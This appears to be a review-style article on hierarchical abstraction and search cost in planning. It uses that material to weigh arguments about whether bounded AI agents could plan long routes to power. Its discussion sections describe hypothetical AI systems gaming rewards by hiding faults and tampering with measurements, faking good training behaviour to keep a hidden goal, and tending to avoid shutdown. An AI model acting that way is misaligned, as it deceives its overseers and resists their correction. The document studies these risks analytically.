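# Hierarchical abstraction and long-horizon planning by bounded agents

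## Search cost, bounded planners and abstraction: the basic terms

Hierarchical planning is a family of artificial intelligence methods for planning how to reach a distant goal. The planner first chooses a few large steps and leaves the details of each step for later. People often plan this way. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cooking dinner, which a cook might break into choosing a recipe, getting the ingredients and preparing the food. An abstract plan is a short sequence of large steps whose details are still open. Refinement means turning one of those steps into more detailed steps that achieve it.

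Agents plan at an abstract level mostly because a long plan contains too many individual actions to compare every sequence. In *Life*, a conference keynote, Russell (2012) estimated that a human life contains about 20 trillion actions, multiplying the seconds in a hundred years by 640 muscles and ten commands per muscle per second. A person choosing a career does not compare sequences of muscle commands that long.

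### States, actions and the cost of flat search

A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the planner's model includes. A primitive action is the smallest action in that model, and it turns one state into another. Depending on the model, it could be a muscle command, as in Russell's calculation, or the slide of one tile in a puzzle. A goal is a state, or a set of states, that the planner wants to reach. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal.

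Two numbers govern how hard it is to find a plan. The branching factor, written b, is the number of actions available at each step. The depth, d, is the number of actions in the shortest plan that works. Flat search means search over sequences of primitive actions, with no hierarchy. If three actions are available at every step, there are 3 sequences of one action, 9 of two, 27 of three and 81 of four, so a search through every sequence up to length four examines 120. The general sum, which Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, gives for a search that works outwards one step at a time, is

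b + b^2 + b^3 + … + b^d

When b is above two, the last term is larger than all the others combined, so the usual shorthand is that flat search to depth d examines about b^d sequences.

Eighty-one sequences are easy to check. With ten actions per step and a goal ten steps away, there are ten billion sequences, which a computer checking a million per second would get through in under three hours. Doubling the length of the plan squares the number of sequences, so if the goal were twenty steps away, the same computer would need about three million years.

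Even a cleverer procedure cannot avoid this if it searches blind, meaning that it knows only the starting state, the available actions and how to recognise a solution. Korf proves this with an imagined adversary. If an algorithm examines fewer than b^d of the end points at depth d, it misses at least one, and the adversary can put the only solution there.

That proof rests on assumptions that real problems often violate. It assumes that every sequence of actions leads to a new state. Korf's counterexample is a graph where each state has two actions but only one new state to reach, so the number of paths grows exponentially while the number of states grows by one per step. A search that remembers visited states crosses this graph in linear time. The proof also assumes a single solution in the worst possible place, but a goal is easier to reach when many different plans lead to it.

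Most important, the b^d count assumes that the planner knows nothing useful about its problem, so it is best read as a benchmark for that case. A heuristic gives the planner some guidance by estimating how far a state lies from the goal. Korf tested one on the Fifteen Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a frame, by adding up how far each tile sat from its proper place. The program solved all 100 random starting positions in a median of 30 minutes on a computer of the time, with solutions averaging 53 moves. Even with only two choices per move, there are about nine quadrillion sequences of that length, so heuristics can save an enormous amount of work. But they seldom stop the work from growing exponentially with depth. Korf cites a result by Judea Pearl that the growth remains exponential when the error in the estimate increases in proportion to the distance, as it usually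 does.

### Uncertain outcomes, value and the planning horizon

So far every action has had a certain result, and the planner has either reached its goal or failed. Much of the work on learning agents uses a more general model, the Markov decision process. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, lists its parts:

- the possible states, and the probability of starting in each;
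- the available actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward, which is a number attached to each such transition;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. How the agent got there makes no difference.

Because an action can have several outcomes, the agent needs a policy instead of a fixed list of actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state the agent might reach. Abel illustrates this with a textbook grid of eleven squares, where the agent can move in four directions, one square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. A policy for the grid specifies a move for every square. The value of a square under that policy is the average total reward the agent would get by starting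 there and following the policy, with later rewards counting for less.

The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86, and if it takes 17 steps it is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. At γ = 0 the agent cares about the immediate reward and nothing else.

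Discounting can represent impatience, but it can also represent the chance that an agent stops running. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of a robot that can break down. Suppose this happens with probability 1−γ after each step. The probability that the robot is still running after t steps is then γ^t, which is also the weight that discounting gives to a reward t steps away. The expected number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. People therefore use 1/(1−γ) as a planning horizon, meaning roughly how far ahead events matter enough to plan for.

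The horizon is only approximate. If every step gives the same reward and γ is 0.95, the horizon is 20 steps, but those steps carry only about 64 per cent of the total weight. The remainder falls below 5 per cent only after about 60 steps. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead places the horizon where half of the weight is gone, which for the same γ is after about 14 steps. Either convention is adequate for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

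The horizon matters because it can become the exponent in b^d. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) say in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planners that search a tree of possible futures usually set their depth to 1/(1−γ). With ten actions per step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the horizon from 10 steps to 20, and a full flat search grows from 10^10 action sequences to 10^20, without counting the different outcomes each action might have. Planners therefore commonly use a shorter horizon than the one used to judge the agent's performance.

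Planning with a short horizon saves computation, and it may also help an agent make good use of a poor model. Jiang and colleagues show that when an agent has estimated its model from limited data, a long horizon lets it choose among more policies, which makes it more likely to settle on one that only looks good because of errors in the model. In their experiments on small random decision processes, the shorter horizon could give better results even when computation was unlimited. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) find support for the same idea in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, especially where the agent sees only part of the state.

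A horizon is a number of steps, and a step can be any length. In Murphy's example, each step lasts a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. If each step lasted a day, the same 20 steps would reach almost three weeks ahead.

### Three kinds of abstraction

Abstraction replaces a detailed version of a problem with a simpler one. An example from Correa and colleagues illustrates the three main ways to do this. Someone leaving work wants to post a letter, but has rarely gone straight from the office to the post office.

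State abstraction leaves out details of the situation. A full description of the walker would include their position to the centimetre, the direction they face, the weather and the coins in their pocket. To choose a route, they need to know little more than which street corner they have reached. A state abstraction treats all situations at the same street corner as one state, so the planner has far fewer states to consider. But an omitted detail may matter, such as the time if the post office is about to close. Abel makes the same point about a hiker whose map of a forest shows only six places. The map is enough for finding the way back to camp but useless for some other problems.

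Action abstraction bundles many small actions into one. "Walk to the end of the street" stands for hundreds of paces, and each pace for many muscle commands. Russell estimates that a single decision to attend a research symposium involves about three billion primitive actions. Bundling makes plans shorter, which produces the large savings in search because plan length is the exponent in b^d. It can also increase b, because a planner that keeps all its small actions and adds some large ones has more choices at every step.

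The walker can also split the goal into subgoals. They stop at a café every morning, and the route from there to the post office is easier to plan, so they decide to go to the café first. A subgoal specifies a place to pass through but not how to get there. Suppose the journey takes twenty steps, with ten choices at each, and the café is exactly halfway. Planning each half separately takes two searches of ten billion sequences instead of one search of 10^20, which cuts the computer's time from three million years to under six hours.

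The café may be out of the way, so the route that is easier to plan may be longer to walk. Correa and colleagues capture this trade-off in a formula. For each leg of the journey, they add the number of steps in the route to the time spent searching for it. The best set of subgoals is the one with the lowest expected total over all the journeys the person might have to make. Whether a subgoal helps also depends on how the planner searches, and a badly chosen one can be worse than none. On a small grid, aiming for the midpoint first reduced the search time of two systematic search methods but increased that of a random walk, which often stumbles on the goal without passing through the midpoint.

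In practice the three overlap. Abel notes that, on some accounts, an abstract action is a behaviour that takes the agent from one abstract state to another. For example, "walk to the café" groups individual steps together, moves the walker between two places on a coarse map and achieves a subgoal. Authors also use different labels. Knoblock (1993), in *Hierarchical problem solving*, divides the field into abstract problem spaces, abstract operators and macro problem spaces, which does not quite match the division above.

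### What makes a planner bounded

A bounded planner is an agent that can examine only a limited number of candidate plans before it acts. All real agents are bounded planners. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian start from the classical ideal of an agent that takes the best action, given its information, at every instant. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. A guarantee of finding the right action eventually doesn't help much either. They point out that a chess program certain to find the right move may take 10^50 times too long.

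The b^d count determines how far ahead a flat planner can look with a given search budget. With ten actions per step, a planner that can examine a million sequences can look six steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would extend that to only nine steps, because each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by ten.

Theories differ on how such an agent should behave. The economist Herbert Simon, who proposed the study of bounded rationality, concentrated on agents that search until they find something good enough by a standard set in advance. Russell and Subramanian's requirement is stricter. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine could run in its environment. The term "bounded planner" is weaker than both, since it means only that the agent has a limited budget, not that it uses the budget well. It is also narrower than the usual sense of "bounded",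 which includes limited information. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), which applies Simon's idea to present-day software agents, counts limited information alongside limited computation and time. A planner can be bounded even with complete information, as a chess player is when they can see the whole position but cannot search the game to its end.

Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, for example through resources, access or influence. The search barrier is the claim that bounded planners cannot find long routes to power because there are too many plans to search. Hierarchy can reduce that number, and *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that under certain assumptions it can turn an exponential search into a linear one. But the planner must first have good abstractions, and Russell and Abel both identify how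 to get them as an unsolved problem. This leaves open whether hierarchy removes the barrier or only moves the difficulty into finding the right abstractions.

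## The claim that long routes to power are beyond a bounded planner

The search barrier is a reconstruction and not any single author's position, although writers on AI risk have defended parts of it. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Power on a large scale takes many coordinated steps.
2. The number of candidate plans multiplies with every step.
3. A bounded planner can examine only a tiny fraction of those plans before it acts.
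4. So it will rarely find a plan that leads to power.

For the first premise, Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) gives examples of what an AI takeover might involve: setting up many companies to raise money, running successful political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories without anyone noticing. Each of these contains thousands of smaller actions. The second premise is the b^d count, and the third follows from it for any agent with a limited budget.

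Like Korf's proof about blind search, the conclusion assumes that successful plans are rare and that nothing guides the planner towards them. Suppose a planner facing 10^20 sequences tests a million of them at random. If only one sequence leads to power, the planner's chance of finding it is one in a hundred trillion. But if one sequence in ten thousand leads to power, the million will include about a hundred that do. A reader commenting under Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so a sceptic has to rule out all of them.

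People are also bounded planners, yet some of them run countries, so either workable routes to power are more common than the argument assumes or people have some guidance that a blind search lacks. The second premise is also open to challenge, because it relies on counting plans in primitive actions rather than in large steps such as "set up a company".

### Search, prediction and execution

Two other obstacles make long plans difficult, and people easily confuse them with the search barrier. The prediction barrier is that nobody can foresee the distant future well enough to know which plan would work. The execution barrier is that an agent with a good plan may still fail to carry it out, because its mistakes add up or because it changes course. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) gives the example of someone who resolves to go to the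 gym every day and then doesn't.

Chess is mostly a search problem, since the players know exactly what every move does. A weather forecaster with unlimited computing power would still go wrong after a while, because small errors in the initial measurements grow. People fail to go to the gym even though it requires little search or prediction.

Each barrier needs a different remedy. Unlimited computation would remove the search barrier but leave the other two largely in place. Evidence that the future is unpredictable, or that agents make mistakes in long tasks, therefore doesn't show that there are too many plans to search.

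### The argument from unpredictability

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman defend a version of the prediction barrier. They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A bridge design serves a short-term goal, since other people can test it before anyone builds the bridge. A strategy for increasing a country's wealth over a generation serves a long-term goal, and nobody can judge it with confidence until someone has tried it.

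Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will one day far outperform people across many fields, and that some will be able to devise strategies lasting years. But they question how much an AI would gain from this ability. Complex weather models predict the next few days much better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead, until even the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where events depend on how large numbers of people react to one another. If so, an elaborate strategy with a reply to every countermove would be of little use, even to a machine that could search all the branches.

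They argue that AI could escape human control only if two hypotheses are true. Hypothesis 1 is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. Hypothesis 2 is that, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They argue against Hypothesis 2, which they think is necessary for loss of control because a hostile AI would face people with AI tools of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. If intelligence brings little advantage in long-term strategy, the firm run by AI would not necessarily win.

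Part of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from a Swedish army entrance test. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But companies also choose leaders for other qualities, such as experience and charisma, which lowers the leaders' average test score even if intelligence helps at every level. The scores also cannot show what an intelligence far above the human range could do. Edelman later agreed, in a LessWrong forum discussion, that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

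Another of Barak and Edelman's claims, about reinforcement learning, comes closer to the search barrier. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the system has to reach the end before it can learn anything useful. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 12 per cent of attempts will get through 20 steps, but fewer than 3 in 100,000 will get through 100. They add that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which an agent in the real world cannot do.

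This is a serious obstacle for a learner that has to find success by chance. It is less serious for one that receives rewards for partial progress, or for a planner with a model for testing actions before taking them. Barak and Edelman do not claim that an AI capable of making and carrying out long-term plans is impossible. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think that such an AI would easily find long plans.

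### Replies to Barak and Edelman

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the use of chaos theory, arguing that resources and technology have no upper limit on the relevant scale. In many chaotic systems, the range of possible states is limited, and the probabilities settle over time into a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point, so detailed knowledge of the present becomes useless for prediction. Economic growth and technical progress have continued for a long time without settling into such a distribution.

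Barak answered that such a system has a trend, which a fairly simple rule predicts best, and a chaotic component, which amounts to noise over long periods. Complex rules are more sensitive to the noise, so in the long run the simple rule matters most for accuracy.

That may be a good defence of the claim about forecasting, but it is less reassuring about power. If simple trends remain predictable, an agent can assume that more money and better technology will probably be useful later, without foreseeing how. It can also revise its plan as events unfold. Unpredictability is most damaging to plans that depend on a particular chain of distant events.

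Another commenter disputed Hypothesis 2 on different grounds, arguing that training for short-term tasks could produce an AI with long-term goals. Suppose developers reward a programming system according to how its code performs in the first hour of use. This also rewards the system for hiding faults and tampering with the measurements. When the developers later discover the tampering and train against it, the system may learn to leave the measurements alone, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that someone would eventually discover, which requires it to care about what happens much later.

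The same commenter described a more direct route, in which a system that already had some long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training so that training would not change that goal. Good performance on short tasks would therefore be compatible with a wide range of long-term goals.

Edelman found this speculative but plausible. He replied, however, that Hypothesis 2 requires this kind of deception to happen "all the time", not just often. He also accepted that the essay's argument should lower some people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe, without ruling it out. Both of the commenter's mechanisms explain how an AI might come to want something in the distant future, but they do not show that it could find a plan for getting it.

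### Proofs about agents that choose the best plan

The usual reason for expecting an AI to seek power is instrumental convergence, a thesis associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The thesis is that certain intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, money helps with most projects, and an agent usually has to keep running to finish anything. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of this thesis, but their proofs generally assume that the agent has already solved the search problem.

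Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions. The agent chooses actions in each region, and some actions produce resources that let it do more in other regions. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region and can take resources from it without permanently using up any of its own. If those resources let it achieve a better result than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy includes taking them.

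The example is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as those regions contain enough 0s, an agent following any optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region it does not care about.

The agent in this model takes the best of all feasible strategies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this may reveal little about which strategies a bounded algorithm would find. They say a powerful but imperfect agent would probably strip the region too, "if it could figure out how to do so". That would be easy in the universe of bits. There are exponentially many strategies, but a planner looking two actions ahead could discover that it is worthwhile to burn a bit in one region and use the energy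 in another, and then repeat the process. A huge number of candidate plans therefore need not make a good one hard to find, but the example leaves open whether real routes to power have such a convenient structure.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved related results for Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to gain reward from there, across the different reward functions it might have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their formula:

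power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the value of starting in state s and following the best possible policy. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Because V\* assumes the best policy, the formula leaves out the difficulty of finding it. By this definition, someone standing in front of a locked safe has as much power as someone who also knows the combination, because in both cases some sequence of turns opens the safe. A bounded planner would find the safe much harder to open without the combination.

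Turner and colleagues then prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, while continuing to run gives the agent a choice between two others. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, continuing to run is better in two cases out of three. The full theorem covers longer sequences of states and compares sets of options by swapping the rewards attached to them.

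Thorstad objects that this counting depends on how the modeller describes the options. If the modeller replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could do nothing but count sheep, the theorem would imply that most agents tend to go there and stay. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, counting them is a poor guide to its behaviour.

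Turner later extended the results beyond optimal agents. His satisficer picks at random from all plans whose expected value exceeds some threshold. In the example with three outcomes, satisficers show the same two-to-one tendency to keep running. So do many other agents that choose between plans only by expected value, including some that choose badly.

This relaxes the assumption about how well an agent chooses, but the agent still has to choose from a set of available plans. Turner illustrates the difference with the video game Pac-Man, where a tendency towards survival appears only in a player who can find the way to a chosen state. A player who moves at random soon gets eaten, but one who picks a final state of the game at random and can steer towards it usually has to survive the first level to get there.

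Turner suggests applying the theorems to the plans that a bounded agent knows how to carry out. The tendency to seek power remains if the power-seeking plans it knows outnumber the others in the way the theorems require. But the search barrier is a reason to doubt that this condition holds, because it implies that the agent would know few long plans for gaining power. Turner also expected that the reinforcement learning methods of the time would not produce agents that sought power in the real world, because their training would not reach the situations where this was possible.

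Even if an agent could search every possible strategy, the case for power-seeking would be incomplete. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents that choose the best of all possible strategies in a finite decision tree. Some positions clearly give an agent more power than others because they let it bring about a wider range of results, but many positions can't be ranked this way. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to secure the few good ones. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost total power.

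### From useful plans to plans an agent considers

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often combine:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

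Thorstad separates Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization mainly because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many projects, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The search barrier is another reason Goal Pursuit might not follow from Goal Realization. An agent without such scruples might still not rob the bank because it never thought of a way to do it.

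Carlsmith's list of conditions for dangerous power-seeking makes room for this possibility. In an essay written after the 2024 framework, Carlsmith includes four conditions on how the agent plans:

- it can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out;
- this planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand;
- it follows its chosen plan consistently enough to complete it;
- its search includes a "rogue option", meaning a plan to gain power in ways its developers did not intend.

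The agent must also care about the results of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a programming task may have no time to seize more computers. Finally, the agent must prefer its best rogue option to its best alternative, given the chance of failure and anything it would dislike doing along the way.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives human examples of two ways an agent's search can miss a rogue option. Someone fetching a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the idea at once if they did. A sociopath who feels no guilt may never think of robbing an elderly neighbour. Only the sociopath's case fits the search barrier, because he would have judged the plan excellent and chosen it if he had thought of it.

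Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the planning conditions by default. Companies want AI that can run a business or carry out a scientific experiment, and such work requires searching broadly for ways to achieve distant goals. An AI that understands the world well enough to do these tasks would probably also recognise routes to power and what it could gain from them.

This is a prediction about what developers will build and does not explain how the search would work, but it challenges the idea of a search barrier. If an agent can find a workable five-year plan for expanding a company, the number of possible action sequences has not stopped it, and the plan already involves gaining money, staff and influence. To defend the barrier, a sceptic would have to show that routes to greater power are harder to find than plans like this one, not just that they are long.

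## Solving a simplified problem first: abstraction hierarchies in classical planning

An agent cannot find a workable five-year plan for a company by flat search. One of the oldest alternatives in AI is to solve a simplified version of the problem and use the solution as an outline for the real one. Allen Newell and colleagues used this idea in their General Problem Solver in 1959, and Earl Sacerdoti built the planner ABSTRIPS around it in 1974. Later researchers worked out how much search the method can save and what it needs to work. They also found cases where it makes planning much harder.

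These programs belong to classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting state and every action has a certain result.

### How ABSTRIPS and ALPINE plan

A classical planner describes a state as a set of facts, such as "the box is in room 2" or "the door is open". Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. To push a box through a doorway, for example, a robot must be next to the box and the door must be open. Afterwards both the robot and the box are in the next room.

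The planner simplifies a problem by ignoring some of these facts. ABSTRIPS gives each precondition a number for its importance and at each level drops those below a threshold. ALPINE, a later program by Craig Knoblock, uses a form of state abstraction that removes the less important facts from the states, actions and goals of the abstract problem.

Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, set out the general procedure:

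1. Use an ordinary flat planner to solve the most abstract version of the problem.
2. Work out which state would follow each step of that plan.
3. Go down one level, which restores some of the missing facts, and treat those states as subgoals. Plan from the start to the first subgoal, from there to the next, and so on until the goal.
4. Join these short plans together.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no facts are missing.

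If the planner cannot reach one of the subgoals, it has to backtrack by going up a level and looking for a different abstract plan.

The standard illustration is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg 1 to peg 3, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, ALPINE's most abstract level contains only the largest disc, and the plan is a single step that moves it to peg 3. The next level restores the medium disc, which has to be on peg 2 before the largest disc can move, so the plan grows to three steps. The last level restores the smallest disc, which has to be moved aside before each of those three steps and then placed on top of the stack at the end. The full plan has seven moves, and the planner never has to reconsider the order in which it moves the larger discs.

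ALPINE found this hierarchy automatically. Designers of earlier planners usually built their hierarchies by hand, which Knoblock, in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, calls "largely a black art". Knoblock's basic method works from the list of actions. It puts all of an action's effects on the same level and its preconditions on that level or a lower one. Moving a disc depends on where the smaller discs are but never on where the larger ones are, so the larger discs go higher in the hierarchy.

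These rules guarantee what Knoblock calls ordered monotonicity, which means that the planner never changes a fact the abstract plan has already settled when it fills in details. He compares this to designing a house, where an architect can settle the layout first, then the framing, then the positions of the electrical outlets, as long as placing an outlet never requires moving a wall.

A detail in one problem may be central to another, so ALPINE builds a new hierarchy for each problem. If a robot only has to move boxes between rooms, it can treat the doors as details and open them on the way. But if the goal is to close a particular door, the robot may have to plan a route to it.

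In one of Knoblock's tests, a robot had to rearrange boxes in a building with seven rooms and several locked doors. ALPINE's top level included only which room each box was in. The middle level added the keys, the locks and the robot's own location, and the bottom level covered details such as opening doors. With this hierarchy, the planner examined 194 nodes instead of 4,069 and took 19 seconds, including the time to build the hierarchy, instead of 195. The plan had 45 steps instead of 76.

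Results on a larger set of 250 random problems were more mixed. With ALPINE, the planner solved every solvable problem in less than 200 seconds, but without it some remained unsolved after 600 seconds. But on easy problems, building and using the hierarchy took more time than it saved. The difference in time was not statistically significant over the whole set, though it was for problems whose solutions had at least 40 steps. Even on those, ALPINE did not significantly outperform a flat planner with hand-written search rules for that domain.

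### Why search can fall from exponential to linear

*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) gives a general form of Korf and Knoblock's argument for reducing an exponential search to a linear one. Let l be the length of the final plan and k the refinement ratio, which is the number of steps that replace each abstract step at the next level down.

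Suppose there are three actions to choose from at each step, the final plan has 64 steps, and k is 4. The planner first finds an abstract plan of 4 steps. It refines each of those into 4 more detailed steps, making 16, and then refines each of the 16 in the same way to reach 64. In total it solves 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 subproblems, each four steps long. There are 3^4 = 81 sequences of four steps, so the planner examines 21 × 81 = 1,701 sequences. Flat search would examine 3^64, or about 3.4 × 10^30. A computer that checks a million sequences per second would finish the hierarchical search in about two milliseconds and the flat search in about 10^17 years.

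For m levels the plan has l = k^m steps, and the number of subproblems is

1 + k + k^2 + … + k^(m−1) = (l − 1)/(k − 1)

Each subproblem costs about b^k, so for a long plan

total cost ≈ b^k × l/(k − 1)

The plan's length, l, is no longer in the exponent. As long as k stays the same, b^k is constant, and the number of sequences the planner examines grows in proportion to l. A plan four times as long, with 256 steps, would need one more level in the hierarchy, and the planner would examine 6,885 sequences. Flat search would examine about 10^122.

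To keep k constant, the planner needs another level each time the plan becomes k times longer. With only one abstract level, it could solve the 64-step problem by finding a plan of 8 steps and refining each of those into 8. That takes nine searches of 3^8 sequences, or 59,049 sequences in total, which is still far fewer than flat search needs. But this number grows roughly as √l × b^√l, which is exponential in the square root of the plan's length, and reaches about 730 million at 256 steps.

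Montgomery and Durfee extended the analysis to groups of agents. If different agents solve the subproblems at each level simultaneously, the elapsed time depends only on the number of levels. In the 64-step example, the elapsed time would be the time needed to examine 3 × 81 = 243 sequences, but the total computation would not fall.

A single planner can get a similar benefit if it starts acting before its plan is complete. It could find the four-step outline, refine only the first step, and then refine only the first step of the result. That also takes 243 sequences, and it gives the planner its first few primitive actions while leaving the rest for later. But unless the planner knows that the remaining steps can be refined too, it may start a plan that it cannot finish.

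### The conditions for a linear search

Knoblock's derivation, which he published as Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, depends on several conditions besides the growing number of levels:

- The branching factor is similar at every level.
- The subproblems are about equally long. If one of the 21 subproblems took 20 steps instead of 4, it alone would cost 3^20, or about 3.5 billion sequences.
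- The planner can solve each subproblem independently. If four of them interacted so closely that it had to solve them together, it would be searching for a 16-step plan, which costs 43 million sequences.
- The planner never has to backtrack from one level to another.
- The final plan is not much longer than the shortest one. It can be longer by a constant factor, such as two, but the factor must not grow with the problem.

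The condition about backtracking holds when the hierarchy has the downward refinement property, which guarantees that if the problem has a solution, the planner can refine every abstract plan into a working plan without going back to change it. Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee this. For example, ALPINE's top-level plan may send a box through a door that the robot cannot unlock. Filling in the details would not disturb the abstract plan, but no set of details makes it work, so the planner has to find another route for the box.

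*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* acknowledges that the conditions "would be difficult to guarantee in general". The calculation therefore shows how much a very good hierarchy can save, not how much a planner will save on an ordinary problem.

### What the Tower of Hanoi shows

The Tower of Hanoi satisfies all the conditions, which made it the natural test. *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990) reports an exponential saving with breadth-first search, which tries all the shorter sequences before any longer ones. The saving was smaller with depth-first search, which follows one sequence as far as possible before trying another. A depth-first planner may find a solution early, which leaves less unnecessary search for abstraction to eliminate. When Montgomery and Durfee later repeated the comparison, their program's running time grew exponentially without abstraction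 and in proportion to the length of the solution with it.

But the shortest plan for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three discs, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. A search that is linear in the length of the plan is therefore still exponential in the number of discs, and no planner that lists every move can avoid this. Bäckström and Jonsson question the value of the demonstration because they consider a problem with exponentially long solutions unrealistic.

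Measuring the saving against b^l also exaggerates it, because a flat search that remembers which arrangements it has visited doesn't need to examine every sequence of moves. Each disc can be on one of three pegs, so n discs have 3^n possible arrangements. With seven discs, the shortest plan has 127 moves, and there are an astronomical number of sequences of that length, but the search would need to examine at most 2,187 arrangements.

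The saving is more modest on a real map. In *Speeding Up Problem Solving by Abstraction*, Holte, Mkadmi and colleagues tested a method that groups the locations on a map into regions, finds a route between regions, and then fills in the streets. It uses no list of preconditions and effects. On a road map of Pittsburgh, it needed almost 30 times less search than breadth-first search, and its routes were at most 33 per cent longer than the shortest ones. That saving is valuable, but a city has few enough junctions that flat search can manage without abstraction.

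Holte and colleagues also found that ALPINE depends heavily on the problem's description. It finds a useful hierarchy for some descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi, but none when a single general action covers the moves of every disc. It also finds none for the standard description of the Blocks World, a simple problem about stacking blocks. Since the puzzle is the same under any description, part of ALPINE's success on the Tower of Hanoi came from the person who chose the description.

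### When some abstract plans cannot be refined

In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang studied what happens when a hierarchy lacks the downward refinement property. They had found in experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner that abstraction could slow planning when many abstract plans proved unworkable.

The two main quantities in the model are p, the probability that the planner can refine a given abstract plan to the next level, and B, the number of refinements of each plan that it may have to consider. If p is 1, the hierarchy has the downward refinement property, and the amount of work is linear, as before.

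The planner also does little work when p is very small. If p is less than 1/B, each abstract plan has on average less than one refinement that the planner can refine again, so most bad plans fail after a level or two. For the same reason, a hierarchical planner can often discover quickly that a problem has no solution.

The worst cases lie between these extremes. Many abstract plans there contain a fault that appears only after several rounds of refinement. Each round takes more computation than the last because the plan is longer and has more gaps to fill. Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, call this a phase boundary and conclude that abstraction may not help there.

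In their formula, each additional level in the middle range multiplies the search time by about p × B. With p at one half and B at 10, the factor is five, which is tiny compared with the saving from 10^30 sequences to 1,701. But B is usually large. If a plan has 16 gaps and two ways to fill each, there are 65,536 ways to refine the whole plan. Large values of B also make it rare for p to fall below 1/B, so Bacchus and Yang expect most hierarchies with a low chance of refinement to fall in the slow middle range.

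The formula probably overstates the search effort, because it gives plans within a dead-end branch the same chance of refinement as any other plan, when such a branch is likely to contain fewer plans that can be refined. How much this matters depends on the problem, since a single hidden fault, such as a door that nobody can unlock, may leave many versions of a plan looking workable until a late stage.

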